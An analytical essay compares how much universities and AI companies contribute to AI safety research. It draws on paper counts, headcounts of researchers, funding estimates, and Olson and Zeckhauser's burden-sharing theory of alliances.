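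In 2026, the tracker linked 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text it could retrieve to at least one of its listed safety organisations, programmes or funders. In 2019, it linked 5 of 9. Most of the growth came from outside these specialised organisations, but the figures don't show how much of it came from universities. Many of the other 804 papers from 2026 are probably university work, but the list covers organisations known for safety research, so papers from unlisted companies would also be among the 804. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for this would raise the 2026 share only from 16% to about 17%.

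Acknowledgements also show who paid for the research. Of the tracker's papers, 120 acknowledge Open Philanthropy, 10 the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy thus supported about 5% of the safety papers, and probably somewhat more, since the search covered only the first part of each acknowledgements section. In Gnewuch and Ruas's wider sample of AI papers, 51% acknowledged public or non-profit money, 10% acknowledged company money and the rest named no funder. If safety papers are similar, philanthropies that specialise in AI safety fund much less of the research than ordinary science funders do.

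### Safety as a share of each side's output

Counts of papers favour large institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also calculated the share of each group's generative AI papers that were about safety. After the adjustment for authorship, the share was 12% for academic papers and 16% for corporate ones. On this measure, the companies appear to give safety a higher priority.

The comparison between universities and companies depends on what companies choose to publish. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke classified 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind by title alone. Safety's share of publications fell over time at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. One reader pointed out in reply that companies seldom publish research that makes their frontier models more capable. If they keep that work secret but publish most of their safety research, safety makes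 up a larger share of their publications than of their research.

It would not take much secrecy to remove the difference. The companies' adjusted total is 255 safety papers and 1,272 others. If they had published all their safety research but withheld about 560 papers' worth of other work, the true safety share would be

255 ÷ (255 + 1,272 + 560) ≈ 12%,

the same as the universities'. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they withhold. Strauss and colleagues saw signs of a broad decline in published research between 2023 and 2024, which was especially steep at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons.

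Companies also hold back safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) suggests several reasons. A safety method may make a model more useful and so help competitors, details of a defence may help attackers, and staff may not want to spend time writing a paper. These omissions would lower the companies' safety share rather than raise it. The 12% and 16% are therefore reasonable descriptions of what each side published, but poor evidence of its priorities.

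Publication counts can also miss work that appears in unusual places. Finke's search did not cover Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which may explain part of the decline he found. The conference tracker omits preprints, workshop papers and reports on companies' websites. Strauss and colleagues added research posts from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites, but not from Meta's or from university groups' blogs. The conference tracker probably undercounts companies more than universities, because companies can get attention for a result without a conference, while university students need accepted papers.

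### Subjects

Delaney and colleagues looked more closely at what companies study. They collected 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, drawing on the companies' websites and on preprints whose first author worked at one of the three. Their definition of safety research was much narrower than Strauss and colleagues' and covered only technical work on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm.

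Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. One was about model organisms, and none were about the safety of interacting AI systems or about controlling a model that might be misaligned. Feedback methods make products more helpful as well as safer, which gives companies a commercial reason to study them. Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and designs with built-in safety guarantees to progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or universities supported them.

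Universities have not obviously filled these gaps. In the tracker, which includes both academic and company papers, interpretability accounts for 28% of safety papers and alignment training for 20%. Out of 2,328 papers, 45 are on multi-agent safety, 9 on control and 5 on model organisms. The model organisms count is probably misleading, because each paper gets only one label and a study of emergent misalignment could well be labeled as something else. The low count for multi-agent safety is harder to dismiss, though some of that research may have appeared elsewhere.

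Universities and companies differ more clearly in how much they study what happens after a model's release. In Strauss and colleagues' adjusted data, universities published 53 papers on misinformation and companies published 8. For medical uses, the counts were 53 and 9. They were nearly even, at 28 and 24, for factual and coding errors, which directly affect whether customers will pay for a model. Even academics gave these subjects little attention, perhaps partly because outsiders lack data on how people use the models. All the deployment risks that Strauss and colleagues searched for made up 6% of academic papers and 4% of corporate ones.

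### Who works with whom

The co-authorship study links two institutions if their authors have written a paper together, and the link is stronger if each contributed several authors. For institutions with a and b authors on a paper, the link's strength is ln(1 + a × b). Five authors from each institution give a strength of 3.3, while nine from one and one from the other give 2.3. An institution is central if it has strong links to others that are well connected.

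Elite universities dominated the top of this ranking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most papers in the sample but ranked much lower, so the students described them as more inward-looking. A paper written entirely by one company's staff adds no links to other institutions, however many people read it. Low centrality is therefore a sign that a company works alone, but it doesn't measure the influence of its work.

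Strauss and colleagues also found surprisingly little co-authorship between their companies and universities. The tracker suggests more collaboration. If Google DeepMind has authors on 107 papers and leads 42, other organisations lead the remaining 65, or about 60%. Some of this share comes from the lenient rule for naming other organisations as leads. Companies may also present their joint projects at conferences and publish more of their in-house research on their own websites, in which case both findings could be correct for the papers they cover.

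The choice of 200 papers probably also affects the network. The students started with landmark papers and added others from social media, online forums and reading lists. This is a sensible way to find what insiders consider important, but it leaves out most of the field. MATS alone has contributed to roughly 185 papers, and many fellowship papers have mentors from universities and companies. Including more fellowship papers could move the fellowships closer to the centre of the network.

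People with several affiliations make up less than 10% of authors but more than 60% of the quarter of authors who most often connect others in the network. Many of them moved between universities and companies mid-career, so some of the universities' centrality comes from people who also belong, or used to belong, to a company.

### Which results hold up

The universities' lead in the number of safety papers is the most secure result. To match the six universities' 438 adjusted papers, the five companies would need another 183, or 72% more than they published. The companies may have that much unpublished safety research, but the six universities are only a small part of academia. By ETO's figures, those six contributed to at most 22% of American safety articles from 2019 to 2024. Eight of the ten largest producers of safety articles in ETO's data are universities or public academies, as are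 eight of the ten with the most highly cited articles.

The conference tracker also supports this conclusion. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined 232 papers under the any-affiliation rule, about 10% of the safety papers whose full text the compilers could retrieve. The true share is lower if some papers have authors from more than one of the three. Other companies and non-profits wrote some of the remaining 90%, but universities would lose their lead only if they wrote surprisingly little of it.

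A few companies also have a real citation advantage over universities, but industry as a whole does not. Google's articles received more than twice as many citations on average as Carnegie Mellon's in ETO's data, and OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had an even larger advantage over the universities in Strauss and colleagues' wider sample. IBM, the third-largest corporate producer of safety articles, averaged 45 citations per article in ETO's data, fewer than any of the universities in the table above.

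Rankings of individual institutions are much less reliable, since Google can drop from first place to seventh in a new edition of the same database. A quoted ranking should at least come with the years it covers, its definition of safety and its rule for crediting papers to institutions.

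## Whether burden-sharing comparisons undercount universities

Publication counts compare what universities and companies produce. To judge whether each side does its fair share for AI safety, people also need to know what the work costs and what each could afford. Economists call this a burden-sharing comparison. Much of the theory comes from research on why some members of military alliances spend more on defence than others.

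### Public goods and large contributors

A good is public if nobody can feasibly stop people who didn't pay for it from enjoying it, if one more person can enjoy it at little or no extra cost, or both. National defence is the usual example, because an army that deters an invasion protects tax evaders as well as taxpayers.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, argued that an alliance's large members tend to carry a disproportionate share of its costs, even if every member follows its own interests. They called a member "large" if it placed a high absolute value on the shared good, as countries with high national incomes usually do. They imagined two allies called Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. In the illustrative numbers below, each unit of defence costs 2.5.

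| Unit of defence | Worth to Big Atlantis | Worth to Little Atlantis |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 |
| Second | 8 | 4 |
| Third | 6 | 3 |
| Fourth | 4 | 2 |
| Fifth | 2 | 1 |

Alone, Big Atlantis would buy four units of defence and Little Atlantis three. As allies, both benefit from every unit that either one buys. Once Big Atlantis has bought four, a fifth is worth only 1 to Little Atlantis and costs 2.5, so Little Atlantis buys none. Big Atlantis then pays the whole cost, although a third of the benefit goes to its ally. The alliance also ends up with too little defence, because the fifth unit would be worth 3 to the two countries together but neither will buy it alone.

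The split is less extreme in practice, but Olson and Zeckhauser found the expected pattern in NATO. In their mid-1960s data, the United States spent 9.0% of its national output on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across 14 members, the size of the economy and the share spent on defence had a statistically significant rank correlation of 0.49. The main exception was Portugal, which spent 7.7% despite having the second-smallest economy. Olson and Zeckhauser mention that Portugal used troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola, a purely national aim that also strengthened the alliance. Without Portugal, the correlation would be about 0.73. Zeckhauser later saw the same pattern in the oil cartel OPEC, where Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer, had to make disproportionately deep production cuts to keep prices high.

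Published safety research fits the definition of a public good well. Any company can run Cybench without paying Stanford or leaving less of it for others. Unpublished research and filters that suit only one company's product are mostly private goods. Even published research brings private benefits, since a company may get a more reliable product and a doctoral student needs papers to graduate. These benefits can lead a contributor to do more than its interest in the shared good would justify, as the war in Angola did for Portugal.

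If safety research worked like NATO, the actors with the most at stake, probably governments and frontier developers, would carry most of the burden, and universities could leave the work to them. But universities, unlike small NATO members, have much of their work paid for by governments and donors, so a large academic contribution would not refute the burden-sharing theory or prove that academics are unusually generous.

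### Contribution and means

A burden-sharing comparison divides what each side contributes by what it could contribute. For NATO, the measures have mostly been defence spending and gross domestic product (GDP). According to an article on the website E-International Relations, even this ratio is open to dispute, because the comparison changes when economists adjust GDP for price differences between countries.

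The choice of measure matters even more for AI safety. Suppose a company spends $50 million of its $10 billion budget on safety and a university department spends $1 million of its $10 million. The company spends fifty times as much money, but only 0.5% of its budget, compared with the department's 10%. Zeckhauser observes in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons* that each country in climate negotiations promotes whichever principle favours it. Companies and universities have the same reason to prefer different measures.

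### Counting people

The most detailed recent headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese listed organisations that work on technical AI safety and estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each one had, where two half-time researchers make one FTE. The list has 67 active organisations with an estimated 604 FTEs in total. A separate list for policy, governance and advocacy has about 500 FTEs.

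Sixteen of the active technical entries are university groups, with a combined 131 FTEs, or 22% of the total. This is already more than the combined 90 at Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30), OpenAI (15) and Meta (5). Non-profits, smaller companies and the UK AI Security Institute account for most of the rest.

These numbers are rough. McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. He gives no rule for counting a professor who spends half the week teaching or a doctoral student who writes one thesis chapter on safety. He includes academics only if they belong to a group he knew of or found in his search. ETH Zürich, where researchers developed AgentDojo, and Princeton, which led the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, have no entries. Peking University is the only Chinese university on the technical list, although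 Tsinghua has the most highly cited safety articles in ETO's data.

McAleese's earlier count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), partly solved this problem with an "other" group, which the 2025 table lacks. Its roughly 80 members were independent researchers, people in training programmes and academics outside the listed groups. He found them among recent authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, so he would have missed professors who publish only at conferences.

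Companies probably also have more safety researchers than the list suggests. One reader told McAleese that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and another was surprised by the low figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese replied that many employees may work on safety only some of the time. A third reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years kept rising, apparently because he kept finding people who had been in the field all along. The reader inferred that the true total might be 1.5 to 2 times as high, or about 900 to 1,200 FTEs. McAleese thought that changes in his method explained part of the rise.

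Counting authors gives a much larger estimate of the field's size. Roytburg and Miller found 20,690 authors behind their 6,442 papers on AI safety and ethics. But that total counts someone who helped with one paper in six years the same as someone who worked on safety full time. If only one author in 20 did the equivalent of full-time work, the total would be about 1,000 FTEs, including those in ethics.

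### Counting money

Universities look much less important in McAleese's estimates of spending. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which he updated in January 2025, puts academia's usual contribution at about $1 million a year, or $11 million in 2023 because of the NSF's safety programme. The combined figure for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture is $32 million. The academic estimate is extremely uncertain, ranging from $220,000 to $64 million, depending mainly on whether it includes researchers outside effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and it has funded much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI.

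McAleese estimated the contributions of companies and universities differently. For companies, he multiplied the estimated size of each safety team by the cost of an employee. For universities, he counted only research that EA funders such as Open Philanthropy had not paid for, since he had already counted those funders' grants. For example, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley received $11 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, and that money is counted as the funder's contribution. This method sensibly avoids counting the same money twice, but it classifies academic research by who pays for it rather than who does it.

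Applying the company rule to universities gives a very different result. At $96,000 per student-year, the figure from the earlier example of a $500,000 grant, the 131 FTEs on the 2025 list would cost

131 × $96,000 ≈ $12.6 million a year.

The real cost is probably higher, because professors and postdoctoral researchers earn more than students. Even so, comparing costs favours companies. McAleese estimated that a safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic cost about $600,000 a year, more than six times as much as the student. The company would get that much more credit even if the two did equally useful work. Some of the difference may reflect experience, but companies also have to outbid one another for people who could be building products.

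State-paid salaries are the hardest part to count. A professor at a public university who studies robustness may have no safety grant, in which case their salary won't appear in any database of safety funding. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an earlier tally from the Centre for Effective Altruism, notes that relevant work in mainstream computer science is much harder to assess and to find budgets for.

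### Leech's estimate of adjacent research

Gavin Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, tried to estimate what such tallies leave out. He argued that academics in neighbouring fields might contribute about as much to AI safety as the EA community, mainly because there are so many of them. He estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, while a thorough review of safety research in 2019 covered only about 110 researchers, most of them in or close to EA.

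Leech counted as safety work anything that helps people control artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. He estimated the share of academic AI research that does this, SR, with the formula

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

C is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, and CS is the share of that work that also helps with short-term safety. For example, a classifier that handles noisy images is both more capable and safer. S is the share of AI research aimed at short-term safety, and SL is the share of that research that also helps with long-term safety.

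Leech put his own guesses into an interactive model and warned readers not to trust its averages. The following values are purely illustrative. With 90,000 researchers, C = 80%, CS = 5%, S = 3% and SL = 20%,

SR = (0.80 × 0.05 × 0.20) + (0.03 × 0.20) = 0.014,

90,000 × 0.014 = 1,260 people.

Leech then assumed that adjacent work is 80% less effective than work aimed directly at AGI, which reduces the 1,260 people to the equivalent of 252 dedicated researchers. Assuming it is 98% less effective would reduce them to the equivalent of 25.

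In this example, more than half of the total comes from capabilities research that happens to help safety, which is very hard to verify. S is easier to check. ETO estimated that safety, on its broad definition, made up 2% of AI research between 2017 and 2022. Changing S from 3% to 2% would reduce the total only to 1,080. SL matters much more because it multiplies both terms. If SL were 2% instead of 20%, the total would be 126 people before the 80% discount and 25 after it.

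Leech meant the estimate to be conservative. He ignored industry, every other academic discipline, and professors' influence on students and policy. He also disclosed that he was a doctoral student.

### Replies to Leech

The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right about the two groups' relative contributions. He thought the discount should probably be much larger, because alignment needs focused attention and people trying to do something else will seldom solve its core problems. He guessed that EA did about 70% of all safety work, weighted by value.

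Combining his guess with the illustrative numbers shows how far apart the two were. If 110 EA researchers did 70% of the work and 1,260 academics did the other 30%, the academics' contribution would equal that of

110 × 30/70 ≈ 47 EA researchers,

which implies a discount of about 96%. The two groups would contribute equally at about 91%. Whether academia's adjacent work matters as much as EA's therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured.

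Leech supported his estimate with nine examples of useful academic work, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from their behaviour, and adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against it. Shlegeris objected that these nine had taken academia two decades, whereas Leech had named two EA results from a single year that seemed more important. Leech answered that he had listed only the examples he happened to know and expected there were many more. He agreed that weighting work by value would be better than counting people, and asked whether anyone knew of a review that would allow this. In a later comment, he concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

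Other readers raised different problems:

- Vojta Kovařík thought that working on a relevant topic without knowing about the risks from AI might reduce the value of the work by only 10%, but he would not have been too surprised by 98%. He inferred that getting academics to work on safety for the right reasons could bring huge gains.
- Ben Todd pointed out that most causes get indirect help from neighbouring fields, so counting this help need not make AI safety a lower priority than other causes. Leech replied that the absolute amount still matters to safety researchers, who need to know whether thousands of others are about to join them.
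- Another reader noted that some parts of safety can't replace one another. If alignment and robustness are both necessary, extra work on robustness doesn't make up for a lack of work on alignment.

The last objection is probably the most serious for anyone who wants a single total. Adjacent academic work is concentrated in fields such as robustness and explainability, while the conference tracker recorded only nine papers on controlling models that might be misaligned. Adding a thousand robustness researchers to the headcount would not narrow that gap.

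The discount also probably varies more between subjects than it did in 2020. Many academics now study large language models, so their work on prompt injection or emergent misalignment applies to frontier developers' systems with little adaptation. An 80% discount looks too large for this work, but may be too small for research on fairness in credit scoring. Safety researchers could get better estimates by rating a random sample of academic papers for usefulness without seeing where the authors work.

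Leech also counted some university research as EA work to avoid counting it twice. He guessed that perhaps a third of EA safety work took place at universities. If a third of the 110 researchers worked there, that would be about 37 people, with 73 elsewhere. Adding the adjacent researchers gives universities the equivalent of 289 people at an 80% discount and 62 at a 98% discount. Even at the 98% discount, universities would do nearly half of the work. This calculation leaves out adjacent research in companies, which Leech expected to become more important.

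### Benchmarks, tools and trained researchers

Headcounts and budgets measure what goes into research, but the results can be worth much more to others than they cost. If a university spends $500,000 on a benchmark, and five companies would each have spent the same on their own test, the university has saved them $2.5 million, but a spending comparison includes only the $500,000. Free software such as NNsight similarly saves other groups work. These savings are easy to exaggerate, because some companies would not have built a test at all.

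The value of independent scrutiny is harder to measure. An unfavourable result from a university may be worth more to the public than the same result from the developer, even if the university needed fewer people and less money to produce it.

Universities also train many of the people companies later count as their safety staff. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 65% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024, down from 77% in 2022. The number who joined companies hardly changed (280 to 288), while the number who took academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Across all of computing, the Computing Research Association found that industry hired 61.4% of new American PhDs with known jobs in 2025, based on data from 63 academic units it followed from 2020.

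None of these figures are specific to safety, but they allow a rough estimate. Suppose that 8% of the 288 graduates who joined companies had specialised in safety, about the same as safety's share of papers in the conference tracker for 2026. That would be 23 people a year. If each doctorate took five years at $96,000 a year, training them would have cost

23 × 5 × $96,000 ≈ $11 million,

about a third of what McAleese thought the four companies spent on safety each year. His estimate of company spending includes these people's salaries but not the cost of their doctorates.

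Crediting universities with the full $11 million would overstate their contribution. Doctoral students produce papers while they train, so adding that sum to a tally that already includes their research would count much of the same money twice. Companies and fellowships such as MATS train researchers too. Universities also educate the people who make models more capable, which arguably should count against them if training safety researchers counts in their favour.

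### Ways to count too much

Some academic safety research is older work under a new name. A group that has spent ten years making image classifiers robust can call its next project "AI safety" when a suitable grant appears, which raises the number of safety researchers although nobody has changed what they do. Broad definitions also raise the count. ETO's definition of safety includes all explainability research, but a reader of Leech's post who worked on medical AI had the impression that at least 90% of that research had very little value for understanding how models work.

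Several organisations can also report the same project. Suppose a foundation gives a university $500,000 and a company adds $50,000 in API credits. The foundation reports $500,000, the university $550,000 and the company $50,000. These add up to $1.1 million, twice what the project cost. McAleese removed one such overlap by subtracting Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, which passes the money on. A more complete solution would be to publish one table of who paid and another of who did the work, and never add them together.

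Universities and companies probably share credit with each other less often than with funders. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that AI preprints with both academic and industry authors were only about 23% to 37% as common as they would be if authors teamed up at random. That figure covers all AI research, and some papers whose authors' affiliations were unclear were also collaborations. About half of the papers in Gnewuch and Ruas's sample acknowledged public or non-profit money.

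Academic research also depends on models that companies have paid to train. If a study of Llama needed both Meta's model and a university group, giving Meta and the group full credit each would count the study twice. How much credit Meta deserves depends partly on the alternatives. If the group could have used a Qwen model instead, Meta's release made little difference, but if no other model had the failure being studied, the release was essential. Companies depend on universities too, for ideas and for the students they hire.

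### Undercounting and fair shares

Existing tallies probably undercount universities. McAleese's headcount omits entire universities that produce important safety research, and his spending estimate credits much academic work to donors. But even with a full count, universities could still be doing less than their fair share, because that share depends on their resources.

The share of people who work on safety shows this most clearly. The 131 academics on the 2025 list are about 0.15% of 90,000 academic AI researchers. Adding the equivalent of 252 people from the illustrative version of Leech's model nearly triples the share, to 0.43%. In his spending tally, McAleese estimated that the four companies had 25 to 95 safety researchers among 3,175 employees, or 0.8% to 3%. The data come from different years, and the companies' totals include staff who do no research, so their share would be higher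 among researchers alone. By this measure, universities would still contribute less than companies relative to their size.

Relative to their computing power, universities contribute far more to safety research than companies do, but the comparison is less clear when it uses funding instead. The NSF planned to spend about $7.5 million a year of its own money on its safety programme in 2023 and 2024, or 0.75% of its roughly $1 billion annual computer science budget. McAleese estimated that Google DeepMind spent $1.6 million to $15 million of its roughly $1 billion in yearly expenses on safety, or 0.16% to 1.5%. The two shares may have been about equal, although the NSF also funds safety-related work through other programmes.

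People can also reasonably disagree about whether a contributor's means are the fairest standard, and better data would not settle the question. Olson and Zeckhauser compared each country's share of the costs with its share of the benefits. Environmental policy often follows the principle that whoever creates a risk should pay to reduce it. Applied to AI safety, that principle would assign most of the burden to frontier developers, regardless of how much universities contribute.

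Donors or the public, rather than the university, also often bear the cost of academic safety research. For example, when a state university pays a professor's salary from its general budget, much of the money comes from taxpayers. McAleese's tally includes the donors' money but omits most of the taxpayers' money, so it undercounts the public's share of the burden more than the universities' share.
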